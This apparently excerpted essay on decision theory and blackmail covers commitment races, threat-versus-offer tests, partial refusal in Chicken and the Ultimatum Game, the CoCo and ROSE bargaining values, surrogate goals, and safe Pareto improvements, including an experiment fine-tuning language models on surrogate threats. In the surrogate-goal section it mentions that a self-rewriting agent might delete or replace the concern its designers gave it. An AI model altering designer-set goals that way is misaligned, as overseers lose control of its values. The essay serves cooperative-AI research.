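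In a game of Chicken, suppose one driver commits to going straight, and the other does the same a second later, before learning of the first commitment. They would crash if both commitments became binding immediately. A delay before commitments become binding lets the second driver submit "withdraw my commitment if the other driver keeps theirs", and then swerve. It also gives the drivers time to look for a better outcome, such as both stopping and one paying the other a small sum.

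The second driver could still refuse to withdraw, hoping to frighten the first. The system would also have to be the only convenient way to make a credible commitment, since otherwise agents in a hurry would commit some other way. In blackmail, the delay reduces the risk that a stubborn researcher and a stubborn target will lose $150 million each by favoring whoever registered first. This is a further drawback if the researcher registered first, because the target is then expected to withdraw its refusal and pay.

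A less formal proposal is for an agent to delay thinking in detail about what its adversaries might commit to until it has a sound general approach to bargaining. It could then learn a great deal before choosing a policy, without learning the facts that would tempt it to give in. But to do this safely, the agent has to recognise dangerous lines of thought before following them, and an opponent that doesn't wait may commit in the meantime.

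## Telling a threat from an offer, and refusing in part

An agent that refused every conditional demand would be very hard to blackmail, but it could never buy anything, because a shopkeeper's demand for money is conditional too. "Never give in to blackmail" is useful advice only to an agent that can tell blackmail from trade, and it can't do so just by looking at what it will gain or lose by paying. (In ordinary English, blackmail is a threat to reveal a secret and extortion covers threats in general, but writers on decision theory mostly use "blackmail" for both.)

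### Two demands with the same payoffs

Suppose Alice brings a pump instead of a button to Bob's house. A river is about to flood his cellar and do $10,000 of damage, which the pump would prevent. She wants $1,000 for it. The pump is worth nothing to her, and if Bob turns it down, she must spend $500 to haul it home.

| | Alice brings the button | Alice brings the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Bob pays | Bob −$1,000, Alice +$1,000 | Bob −$1,000, Alice +$1,000 |
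| Bob refuses | Bob −$10,000, Alice −$500 | Bob −$10,000, Alice −$500 |
| Alice stays at home | Bob $0, Alice $0 | Bob −$10,000, Alice $0 |

Once Alice is at the door, Bob's options are the same in both cases, and only the last row differs. If Alice forecasts well, a reputation for refusing keeps her at home, which saves Bob $1,000 when she has the button and costs him $9,000 when she has the pump.

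The rule for fallible blackmailers can be extended to cover both cases. Let B be what Bob loses if Alice stays away, and let t and f again be the probabilities that she approaches a payer and a refuser. A payer then loses B + t(D − B) on average and a refuser loses B + f(L − B), so refusing is the better policy when

f(L − B) < t(D − B)

With the button, B is zero and the inequality reduces to the earlier rule, f/t < D/L. With the pump, B equals L, so the inequality's left side is zero and its right side can't be positive, which means refusing is never better, however well Alice forecasts.

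An agent that chooses policies this way doesn't need a separate rule against blackmail, but it must know the baseline B, which depends on what Alice would do if she expected a refusal.

Some demands combine a threat with an offer. Suppose the flood would do only $4,000 of damage, but Alice can open a sluice and raise this to $10,000. She offers to keep the cellar dry for a fee, and says she will open the sluice if Bob refuses. If she asks for $3,000, Bob gains by being someone who pays, despite the threat. If she asks for $6,000 and forecasts his response well, he should refuse, because without the sluice she could never get more than $4,000 from him.

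### Definitions that use a default

Vladimir Nesov's *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* defines blackmail by comparing your options with a default outcome. In blackmail, someone else's decision leaves you with two options that are both worse for you than the default, and one of them is better for the blackmailer. If both options are better for you than the default, you are bargaining.

Stuart Armstrong gives more detailed conditions in *extortion and trade negotiations*. An extorter can leave things at the default or make a threat. The victim surrenders or resists, and after resistance the extorter carries out the threat or backs down. This is extortion if:

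- surrender is the best outcome for the extorter
- surrender is worse for the victim than the default
- carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than either backing down or the default
- carrying out the threat is worse for the victim than the default

The last condition excludes ordinary haggling, where both sides keep threatening to walk away. If the seller walks away, the buyer is no worse off than before they met. Alice's button meets all four conditions, but her pump doesn't, because Bob is better off buying it than being flooded.

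Armstrong's conditions do not include fairness. He points out that people can extort fair treatment from others, and that many boycotts during the American civil rights movement would count as extortion under some choices of default.

People often disagree about what the default is. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans thought the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union thought countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Armstrong adds that once Soviet ships were heading for the American blockade, the default seemed to be nuclear war, and by that standard practically nothing was extortion.

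He also describes a photographer who sells an adulterous couple the pictures he has taken of them, which looks like plain blackmail. But if the couple merely happened to be in the background of another picture, he may be doing them a favour by suppressing it for a fee. The case is harder to classify if he never looks for such couples, but only photographers who work near popular meeting places can stay in business.

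Armstrong thinks having a settled default matters more than having the right one, since people can adjust to any default they know. This seems reasonable for a society with shared norms, but it is less helpful to a target facing someone who wants to change the default. A negotiator who says that his president is crazy and needs a concession is claiming that things will go badly without one, which means claiming that B is large. If Bob believes that B is $10,000 when it is really zero, he will treat the button as if it were the pump.

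### Tests that derive the default

*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that the default might be what the other party would have done if they were simply maximising their own utility. By that standard, Alice's default is to leave the button alone, since pressing it costs her $500. But an egoist would also walk past a drowning stranger, so a law that punishes people for failing to help would technically extort help from him. The essay accepts this, and suggests that people regard such laws as legitimate because the average person benefits from them.

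A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* proposes telling blackmail from trade by asking what the other party would do if they thought you didn't respond to incentives. Suppose a child is drowning, and a passer-by will rescue her only if you pay him $1,000. He is blackmailing you if he would have rescued her for free under that belief, but offering you a trade if he doesn't care about children and would have let her drown.

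This seems to reward people for becoming cruel, because their threats would then count as offers. The commenter answers that you can also ask whether they would have become cruel if they hadn't expected you to respond. Another objection is that "an agent that doesn't respond to incentives" could be almost anything, including one that gives $1,000 to everybody or one that acts at random.

One can avoid that objection by asking what the other party would do if they expected you to refuse, since refusing is a definite policy. A demand is then extortion if you would be better off being known to refuse it. This is the test that policy selection uses, but it classifies some surprising things as extortion:

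- Ann does all the housework, and tells her flatmate that she will stop unless he does half. He would be better off if she had known that he would never agree and had therefore said nothing.
- A police officer tells a kidnapper that she will shoot him if he kills his hostage.
- A woman will kick and scratch anybody who grabs her purse, and thieves leave her alone because they know this.

So the test doesn't identify who is in the wrong. This is not a mistake for an agent that only wants to do well by its own goals, but it is a good reason for others to worry about such an agent. If it ignores every threat that people make only to influence it, it will also ignore the threat of prison. (The state can answer that it would punish the agent anyway to deter others, as with the prosecutors who make an example of people.)

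The tests can also disagree. Another commenter recalls that nineteenth-century railway companies put deliberately uncomfortable benches in third class so that people would buy second-class tickets. Third class is still better than no train, so compared with that default the company is making an offer. But as with a threat, the discomfort is useful to the company only because some passengers will pay to avoid it. If everybody refused to pay more, the company would have no reason to fit bad benches, but a single passenger who refuses will just have an uncomfortable journey.

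### Whether "blackmail" explains anything

Nesov doubts that his own definition fully captures the distinction between a threat and an offer. By the time you decide whether to pay, you know that the default didn't happen, so it is odd that the default should matter. Yet without a default to compare against, a stranger who doesn't blow up your car would count as giving you a gift.

He suggests that "blackmail" is how it feels when your mind advises you not to cooperate, for reasons you can't inspect. If so, the advice not to respond to blackmail is of little use, because you still have to distinguish blackmail from trade by intuition, which is the difficult part.

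Nesov seems right about the advice, but his question about the default has an answer. The default matters because a policy of refusing leads to it whenever the other party forecasts that policy. Similarly, an FDT agent holding the blackmail letter takes into account a scenario in which no letter came. But the calculation that shows this also tells the agent whether to refuse, so once Bob has compared f(L − B) with t(D − B), he learns nothing more by calling Alice a blackmailer.

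People can seldom do this calculation, so the category is still useful as a shortcut. In one commenter's simple version, you want a trader to choose you but a threatener to choose somebody else. *Factors of extortion scenarios* similarly notes that successful bargaining, unlike paying an extortionist, encourages people to bring you things you want.

### Accepting unfair demands some of the time

If Bob decides that a demand is unfair, he can still sometimes pay. Yudkowsky proposed a compromise in 2013, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. In his example, two agents that can read each other's code play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They get 12 each if both always cooperate and 8 each if both always defect. One agent says that it will defect in one round, and cooperate in the other three only if its partner cooperates in all four.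 If the partner complies, the first agent gets 14 and the partner gets 9.

Yudkowsky thinks the partner should refuse, even though it would get 9 instead of 8 by accepting. If it accepted, anybody who read its code would offer it only this bargain. His principle is that an agent should accept less than its fair share only if the other side also gets less than its fair share.

This leaves room for compromise with an agent that sincerely disagrees about fairness. If the other agent thinks that 11 for its partner and 13 for itself is fair, they can settle on 10 for the partner and 11 for the other agent. Both do better than 8. The other agent gets less than the 12 it could have had from an equal split, so it gains nothing from its view of fairness. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises and generalises this idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

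A commenter suggested letting each side decide what the other gets. The partner would then get 11 and the other agent 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. But the other agent would get 12 however little it allowed the partner, so it would lose nothing by being greedy or spiteful. Others therefore preferred Yudkowsky's version, in which whoever makes a more skewed demand always loses at least a little by it.

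Yudkowsky later gave a simpler rule that uses chance, which underlies his reply about commitment races. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects. If she rejects, neither gets anything. Assume that $5 each is fair. If the proposer demands x dollars for himself, where x is more than 5, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/x. His average gain is then slightly below $5, so he would have done better to propose an equal split.

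| Proposer demands | She accepts with probability just below | Her average gain is just below |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83.3% | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71.4% | $2.14 |
| $8 | 62.5% | $1.25 |
| $9 | 55.6% | $0.56 |

For example, if he demands $9 and she accepts 55% of the time, he makes $4.95 on average and she makes 55 cents. Always rejecting the demand would deter him more strongly but earn her nothing. The rule takes away just enough of his gain to make the demand not worth making. It isn't meant to punish him, which matters if he asked for $9 by honest mistake.

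### The rule in Chicken

The rule helps much more when refusal is disastrous. A published example uses a game of Chicken in which each driver loses 100 if they collide. If only one driver swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, both get 0. The drivers could toss a fair coin to decide who swerves. This would be worth (5 − 1)/2 = 2 to each on average, so the example treats 2 as the fair value.

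Now one driver, the bully, commits to going straight. If the target swerves with probability q, the bully gets 5q − 100(1 − q) on average. This is below 2 as long as q is less than 102/105, or about 97.1%. If the target swerves 97% of the time:

- the bully averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85
- the target averages −0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 100 = −3.97

The bully would have done slightly better by tossing the coin. The target does far better than the −100 it would get by never yielding, but averages 2.97 less than the −1 it would get by swerving every time. It accepts that loss to make bullying unprofitable.

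Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many bullies can be deterred. Suppose that a share k of drivers go straight no matter what. The rest bully a target that always swerves, and toss the coin with one that doesn't. The policies then have these average results:

- Always swerving gets −1.
- Never yielding gets 2(1 − k) − 100k, which is better than −1 if k is below about 3%.
- Swerving 97% of the time gets 2(1 − k) − 3.97k, which is better than −1 if k is below about 50%.

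So occasional refusal remains worthwhile among many more stubborn drivers than complete refusal does.

### Refusing blackmail in part

With blackmail, the fair outcome is presumably that the blackmailer makes no threat and gains nothing. Alice threatens Bob only if the chance that he pays reaches c/(D + c), so he can deter her by paying slightly less often than that.

| Case | Pay with probability just below | Average loss if threatened anyway | Loss from always refusing |
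|---|---|---|---|
| The virus | 60% | about $120 million | $150 million |
| Mechanical Blackmail | 99.9% | about $2,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Alice's button | 33.3% | about $7,000 | $10,000 |

The difference is largest in Mechanical Blackmail, where publishing the information would ruin the blackmailer too. Refusing once in a thousand times is enough to remove her profit, so a target she threatens by mistake will probably lose only $1,000. Partial refusal also weakens Schwarz's objection that an FDT agent accepts ruin to save a dollar. If ruining the target would cost the blackmailer $1,000, the target can pay the dollar about 99.9% of the time and still deter her.

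But if she loses nothing by carrying out the threat, any chance of payment gives her a reason to make it, so only complete refusal deters her. Partial refusal therefore helps most when she would lose a lot by carrying out the threat.

The target also needs randomness that the blackmailer can't predict. If a program decides with a formula in its own code, a blackmailer who reads the code can work out when it will pay and threaten it only then. The program could instead use a physical source of chance, such as radioactive decay.

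### What the rule requires

The target has to know roughly what the threatener stands to gain and lose. If Bob believes that pressing the button costs Alice $2,000, he can pay up to two thirds of the time. If it really costs her only $500, she makes about $500 on average by threatening him. Threateners therefore have a reason to exaggerate their costs. Under the published version of the rule, a target that knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs should not give in at all.

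A policy of partial refusal also has to account for the threatener's other opportunities, as Yudkowsky points out. Suppose the greedy proposer in the Ultimatum Game can make the same demand of a second person if the first rejects it. If each person accepts a demand for $9 with 55% probability, he succeeds with one of them almost 80% of the time and makes about $7.18 on average, well above his fair share.

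Fairness is harder to settle because two honest players can disagree about it, and when they do, both lose. If one sincerely thinks he deserves $7 of the $10 and the other accepts 71% of the time, they waste $2.90 on average. In a complicated negotiation, players may disagree so much about fairness that the rule does almost as badly as never giving in. Players could revise their ideas of fairness when others keep rejecting their offers, but then others could exploit them by rejecting fair offers. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that early artificial general intelligences might make incompatible demands of each other, which could be catastrophic.

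Judging fairness also raises the problem of the default again. If Alice has the pump, an even split of the $10,000 it saves would give her $5,000, so Bob should always accept her price of $1,000. If she has the button, her fair share is nothing, so he should pay less than a third of the time. Bob can use the rule to work out how often to refuse an unfair demand, but not to decide which demands are unfair.

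The rule of refusing threats applies only if the threatener responds to incentives, and someone who has already committed to threatening everybody does not. Supporters of the rule would refuse to dodge even a stone with "Threat" written on it, arguing that fewer people will then throw such stones. This makes sense if somebody is choosing whether to throw them, but it is no reason to stay in the path of an ordinary rockslide.

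Finally, the target must be ready to refuse when the random draw calls for it. The driver in Chicken has to crash three times in a hundred, though swerving would lose only 1. Partial refusal makes the disaster rarer, but a CDT agent would swerve every time unless it had bound itself in advance. Those three refusals still violate MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs principle.

### Bargaining solutions that pay for threats

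A bargaining solution, such as the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, could supply the missing standard of fairness. But many solutions depend on what happens if negotiations fail, and a player can sometimes improve its share by making failure worse for the other side.

The CoCo ("cooperative-competitive") value, which Kalai and Kalai introduced in 2013, shows the difficulty. It applies to two players, Alice and Bob, who can pay each other money. They choose the actions that give the largest total payoff, M. To divide it, they imagine a contest in which each tries to get as far ahead of the other as possible. If Alice's lead in that contest is V, she receives M/2 + V/2 and Bob receives M/2 − V/2.

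Pressing the button would cost Alice $500 and Bob $10,000, so V is $9,500. Their largest possible total is zero, which they get if she doesn't press it. Under the CoCo value, Bob therefore pays her $4,750 not to press it. If she built a button that cost Bob $100,000 instead, he would pay her $49,750.

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the LessWrong writer Diffractor objects that this encourages everybody to invent nastier ways to hurt each other. Diffractor traces the problem to the assumption that having more options never makes a player worse off. In Chicken, a driver whose car was built without a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. Adding a steering wheel lets the opponent start asking the driver to swerve. So a reasonable bargaining solution may have to let extra options hurt a player.

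The Nash bargaining solution shares this problem with the CoCo value, since it also rewards a player who can credibly make disagreement worse for the other. *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) finds a decomposition similar to the CoCo value's for bargaining solutions, and shows that the Nash solution is the only one that satisfies the resulting axiom and doesn't depend on the units of each player's utility.

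Diffractor's first fix was to require that each player's fallback be their best response to the other's. Alice would not press the button if talks failed, so threatening to press it would gain her nothing. But a game may have many such pairs of fallbacks, with no obvious way to choose among them. A commenter also objected that an updateless agent might adopt the hostile fallback as a policy and genuinely intend to carry it out, since the policy benefits the agent.

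### The ROSE value

In September 2022, Diffractor proposed a more precise solution, the ROSE value, which stands for "random-order surplus extraction". With two players, it works like this:

1. A coin toss decides who goes first.
2. If it is Alice, she chooses an act and assumes that Bob will respond in whatever way is best for him. She pays him just enough to choose the response with the largest total instead, and keeps the rest.
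3. Bob promises her the same gain if they both switch to the acts with the largest total overall, and keeps whatever is left.
4. Each player's value is the average of what they get when they go first and when they go second.

Let S_A be the most that Alice can extract by going first:

S_A = max over a of [ max over b of (U_A + U_B) − max over b of U_B ]

where a and b are Alice's and Bob's acts and U_A and U_B are their payoffs. S_B is the same with the roles reversed. Alice's ROSE value is then

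M/2 + (S_A − S_B)/2

If she presses the button, the total and Bob's own best payoff both fall by $10,000, so the damage cancels out of S_A and leaves only her $500 cost. She does best not to press it, which makes S_A zero. S_B is also zero, so she gets nothing. A more destructive button wouldn't help her.

The ROSE value keeps several attractive properties. Players always reach the largest possible total, and nobody gets less than they could guarantee on their own. Small changes in payoffs make only small differences to the result, adding a duplicate of an existing option makes none, and identical players get equal shares. It also gives up some:

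- Having more options can hurt a player, as in the example of the steering wheel.
- With more than two players, one can't work out what a group should get by treating it and everybody else as two large players.
- Nobody gets more than the highest payoff available to them in the original game, so somebody who greatly benefits others may get very little in return.

When players can't pay each other, a single bargaining problem may have several ROSE solutions, and Diffractor had not proved that every game has one. Each solution is at least as good for both sides as tossing a coin and letting the winner pick their favourite outcome among those the loser wouldn't walk away from. Making disagreement worse matters only if the option of walking away was limiting what somebody could demand.

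Diffractor calls the solution threat-resistant, not threat-proof. Harm that a player can inflict whatever the other does doesn't affect the solution, but a player can still profit by making harm conditional on the other's choice. If we add "press the button unless Bob hands over $1,000" to Alice's possible acts, and handing over the money to Bob's, his best response is to pay, so S_A rises to $1,000 and her ROSE value to $500. Alice is still rewarded for a threat, but the $500 is less than the $4,750 she gets under the CoCo value, and it depends on how much she demands, not on how much damage she could do.

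The pump example shows why it would be hard to exclude such acts. If Alice can only hand over the pump or keep it, her ROSE value is zero, and Bob gets the pump for free. A critic raised the same objection about a baker, who would get a cent for a loaf he had already baked, though he would at least recover the cost of his ingredients if the parties negotiated before he bought them. To let Alice charge for the pump, we have to add "hand it over only if Bob pays $1,000" to her acts.

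| What Alice gets | CoCo value | ROSE value | ROSE value if she can make her act conditional on $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button | $4,750 | $0 | $500 |
| Pump | $5,000 | $0 | $500 |

In this example, the ROSE value gives the extortionist nothing only when it also gives the seller nothing. Once conditional demands count as actions, it rewards both equally. According to a later comment on the proposal, another candidate provably avoids the problem of conditional threats, but much of it remains to be checked.

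## Changing the agent's goals instead of its decision theory

A designer can also make an agent resist blackmail by changing its goals and keeping its decision theory. Schwarz, who thinks FDT gives bad advice to somebody who has already received a threat, prefers this approach. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines that Stormy knows of an indiscretion by Donald and considers blackmailing him. If Donald refuses and exposes her blackmail, they both suffer, so he pays if he is purely self-interested. But if he is proud and would rather they both suffer than submit, CDT recommends refusing. Stormy can foresee this, so she leaves him alone.

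### How much pride an agent needs

In the virus example, a CDT agent refuses if yielding costs it more than $50 million on top of the demand. In general, this added cost has to exceed L − D, the damage minus the demand. For the same damage, an agent therefore needs more pride to refuse a small demand than a large one.

Vengefulness works a little differently. Suppose that every dollar the threatener loses is worth w dollars to the agent. Refusing makes her lose c and paying makes her gain D, so the agent refuses if

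w > (L − D)/(c + D)

| Case | Pride: added cost of yielding must exceed | Vengefulness: a dollar of the threatener's loss must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| The virus | $50 million | $0.20 |
| Mechanical Blackmail | $999,000 | about $1 |
| Alice's button | $9,000 | $6 |

A mildly vengeful agent refuses the researcher because the virus would ruin the researcher too. Pressing the button hardly hurts Alice, so to refuse her, Bob would have to want to hurt her six times as much as he wants to avoid losses of his own.

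A proud agent has two advantages over one that refuses because of an earlier commitment. It satisfies MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs, since it prefers the result of refusing even when it is certain that the virus has been released. It also has no wish to lose its pride, because it can foresee that it would then yield, and it counts yielding as a loss. A CDT agent with a binding device, by contrast, would want to remove the device once the message arrived.

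But a fixed amount of pride protects the agent only against threats below a certain size. If yielding carries an added cost of $60 million, the agent refuses the original virus but pays a researcher whose virus would do $170 million of damage. An FDT agent facing a perfect forecaster refuses no matter how great the damage is. The proud agent also has to tell threats from offers. If Bob's pride makes him turn Alice away when she has brought the pump, he loses $9,000.

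### The evolutionary case

Schwarz accepts that situations like blackmail were common in our evolutionary history, and asks whether evolution should therefore have favoured people who make the supposedly irrational choice. He answers that evolution could have produced the same behaviour by shaping what people care about. For a full account, he recommends Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and a chapter of Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions*.

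The argument is that natural selection favours traits for their average effects over many lives. A person's temper affects how others treat them before any quarrel begins, so a readiness to take ruinous revenge can be an advantage if it prevents enough quarrels. The condition is again f/t < D/L, with the losses measured in surviving offspring. This works only if other people can recognise a vengeful person. If they can't, a lone vengeful person among people who give in gets as many threats as they do and suffers more from them.

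Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) likewise remark in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* that retributive emotions and intuitions about fairness seem to give many people credible commitments, although people have few other ways to bind themselves.

Other changes to a CDT agent's preferences can make her act as FDT recommends in other problems. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against her clone, a CDT agent who cares about the clone's sentence as much as her own stays silent. She still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. They may be more likely to arise for programs that others can copy and read.

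### Copied code and ruinous fights

In Retro Blackmail, a CDT agent that has no pride when the researcher copies its code won't give itself any afterwards, for the same reason that it declines the patch. Pride deters the researcher only if it was in the code that the researcher copied. An inherited temper comes early enough to deter blackmail, because a person has it before any blackmailer takes an interest in them.

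A more serious problem is that the preference still applies when it no longer deters anybody. If the researcher releases the virus against everybody, an updateless agent that knows this pays $100 million, whereas a proud agent loses $150 million every time.

Vengefulness can also start fights. Suppose two agents each value every dollar the other loses at 25 cents, and each can spend $10 million to do the other $60 million of damage. The damage is worth $15 million to the attacker, which is more than the attack costs, so both attack even if neither has made a threat. Each ends up $70 million poorer, and both would have preferred peace, even counting the value they place on the other's loss. A designer could make the agents vengeful only towards whoever threatens them first, but they could still end up fighting if they disagree about who made the first threat.

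Baumann points out in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that defences which make threats less profitable also give threateners a reason to punish agents for adopting them. This is one reason he prefers a defence that leaves the threatener no worse off, though he doesn't consider the objection decisive and accepts that vengefulness may turn out to be valuable.

### Giving threats a harmless target

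Baumann's alternative is a surrogate goal, a new and otherwise worthless goal that an agent adopts so that threats will target that goal instead of something valuable. In his example, an agent that wants to stay alive also comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. A threatener can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill the agent. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, Baumann published it the following year, and Yudkowsky independently came up with a similar idea.

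The agent can also build the concern into a successor or delegate. Suppose Bob lets a program handle his affairs, and the program pays 60% of the people who make threats like Alice's. Alice demands $1,000 and will press her button if the program refuses, which costs her $500 and Bob $10,000. On average, Bob loses 0.6 × $1,000 + 0.4 × $10,000 = $4,600, and Alice gains 0.6 × $1,000 − 0.4 × $500 = $400.

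Bob now gives the program the goal of preventing Alice from burning her own money. It responds to a threat to burn $499 exactly as it responds to a threat to press the $500 button. Alice can therefore threaten to burn the money instead, making the same demand with the same chance of success. Carrying out that threat costs her a dollar less and doesn't harm Bob.

| | Bob's average loss | Alice's average gain |
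|---|---|---|
| Alice threatens to press the button | $4,600 | $400 |
| Alice threatens to burn $499 | $600 | $400.40 |
| The program always refuses, and Alice foresees this | $0 | $0 |

The surrogate goal saves Bob $4,000 but doesn't make him harder to extort. He still pays $1,000 in 60% of cases. A policy of refusing would save him the other $600 if Alice foresaw it. If she didn't, or if she had committed to threatening everybody, refusing would cost him $10,000 without the surrogate goal but nothing with it. Surrogate goals are therefore most useful when the two sides misjudge each other, because that is when refusing is most dangerous.

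Surrogate goals also work better with copied code. If Bob adds the surrogate goal after Alice has copied the program, she has a reason to look at the new version because it offers her a threat that takes slightly fewer resources. She would have no such reason to look at a patch that made the program refuse. A CDT agent can see that showing her the change will affect which threat she makes, so it has a reason to adopt the goal even then. If she never learns of the change, the program responds to the button as before, and Bob is no worse off.

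### Getting the threatener to accept the substitute

Alice has to believe that the program really cares about its surrogate goal. People usually infer what an agent values from what it does, but a good surrogate goal should have almost no effect on behaviour outside threats. If the agent ignores platinum spheres, Alice has little reason to believe it cares about them, but hunting for them to convince her wastes money. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann suggests that designers could avoid this trade-off by making an AI system's goals open to inspection.

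It also helps to announce the change beforehand. An agent that already hates the spheres would want to keep this secret, because anyone who finds out can threaten it with one.

The harmless threat must also suit Alice at least as well as the harmful one, and she may be the only one who knows whether it does. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a threatener who knows better than her target how much each threat would hurt her own interests, for instance her reputation. If burning money in public would embarrass Alice, and she would pay more than $1 to avoid that, she goes back to threatening with the button.

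Bob could compensate Alice by having the program yield to the harmless threat 62% of the time instead of 60%. This makes up for embarrassment worth as much as $80, and Bob's average loss rises by only $20, to $620. But an Alice who doesn't mind the embarrassment now gains about $430 instead of $400, so threatening Bob becomes more attractive. Baumann wants a surrogate goal to change how attractive threats are as little as possible.

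Alice might also make both threats together to put more pressure on the program. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal without an upper limit, such as a dislike of platinum spheres that grows with the sphere's size. A threatener who wants to make a stronger threat can then threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of also threatening the agent's life.

The right surrogate goal is harder to choose when a threat affects several people. A threat to kill an agent also pressures any relatives who want it to live. If each relative has adopted a different surrogate goal, a threat against one of these goals pressures only one person, so the threatener may prefer the original threat.

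### Getting the successor to treat it as real

The program may reason that it can refuse because burned money hurts nobody. If it refuses, Alice's harmless threats stop working and she goes back to threatening to press the button.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can avoid this. They wrote 101 scenarios with an ordinary threat, such as spending $100 on advertisements attacking the user's business, and a matching threat to burn $100. A method succeeds if the model gives in to the threat to burn money as often as it originally gave in to the ordinary threat.

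One method simply explains surrogate goals in the prompt. Another fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on examples of the desired responses. A third has the model work in three separate conversations:

1. It decides whether the message contains a threat to burn money.
2. If so, it rewrites the message as the corresponding ordinary threat.
3. It responds to the rewritten message, without seeing the original or any mention of surrogate goals.

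Without the separation, the model could give in less often because it knows the threat is harmless. Oesterheld and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model for the rewriting step.

End-to-end fine-tuning matched the original responses best, the three-step method came close, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. When money might burn without anyone making a threat, it changed the models' choices by about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

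These results come from models much older than today's, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They show only that a model can learn the right response when its only choice is whether to give in. A real target might answer the advertisements with a campaign of its own, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burned money would be. The experiments measured only how targets respond, not whether threateners would switch to the harmless threat.

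An agent that can rewrite itself may not keep the surrogate goal. Once it dreads the platinum sphere, it has a reason to protect itself by adding another surrogate or by deleting its concern about spheres. Yudkowsky considered a similar proposal a failure for this reason. Baumann replies that the agent could also come to care about keeping its new values, though he isn't sure how best to arrange this. He adds that a UDT agent needs no new goal. It can adopt a policy of taking threats involving the sphere seriously, because that policy leads threateners to choose the harmless threat. A CDT agent with its old goals would have no reason to pay once Alice had threatened to burn her own money.

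### Safe Pareto improvements

Bob doesn't need to know how often the program pays. If it pays with probability q, the surrogate goal saves him (1 − q) × $10,000 on average and saves Alice (1 − q) × $1, so neither loses whatever q is. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in a research agenda on preventing conflict between AI systems, uses the term safe Pareto improvement for any change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off regardless of their original strategies. (A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.)

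Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert containing oil. Each can demand the desert or refrain, and each can raise an army or send only its leader. A country without an army is open to invasion, so both raise one. If both then demand the desert, they go to war. The two parliaments leave the decision to expert commissions and can't predict what the commissions will do.

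The parliaments can improve matters by telling the commissions to leave the armies at home, and to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war:

| Choices | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions are to assume | Real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
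| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands. If each would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, both countries' average payoffs rise from 0.75 to 1. The size of the gain depends on that probability, but neither country ever loses. Each parliament makes its instruction conditional on the other's, because otherwise one country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour.

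Formally, let Π(G) be the outcome the delegates reach in a game G, and u the payoffs to the original players. A new game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if

u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G)) with certainty, for every player

To show this, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that delegates never choose an option that is worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't change how the delegates play. Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that delegates play two games in corresponding ways if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. The second assumption is open to doubt, because people often coordinate by names and context. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the description of the game should include any context that matters.

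The parties can gain from a safe Pareto improvement without agreeing on what is fair, because it makes failure to reach a deal less harmful. Unlike a bargaining solution, it doesn't settle how they should divide what they are arguing over. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the same reasoning to an outsider who decides which game other people will play but can't predict how they will play it.

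### Simulated wars and renegotiation

Two sides can also agree to bargain exactly as they otherwise would and, if bargaining fails, to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. A simpler version is a lottery for the disputed territory in which each side's chance of winning equals its chance of winning a real war. This keeps the balance of power and avoids the destruction, but the sides have to agree on those chances.

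Programs that can read each other's code can do something similar, which *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls renegotiation. Suppose one AI system demands half of some resource, while another demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Each submits a program that makes its original demand. If the demands clash and both programs are written to renegotiate, each proposes a less destructive outcome, such as a struggle without the device. If the proposals match, the programs take that outcome.

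An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. According to a summary by the Center on Long-Term Risk, under certain conditions each agent has a reason to use a program of this kind, and each ends up at least as well off as in the efficient outcome it likes least. In a standoff over the virus, the target would lose at most the $100 million demanded, and the researcher would lose nothing. Neither side has a reason to be more stubborn, because the fallback gives it no more than it would get by giving in completely.

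The conditions are strict. The agents must choose their programs independently, and each must be able to verify what the other's program would have done against different opponents. No agent may expect the others to bargain harder against agents willing to renegotiate. The Center's agenda adds that one of the published algorithms needs reworking, because it offers the fallback unconditionally and so invites exploitation.

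### Keeping the danger but selling the loss

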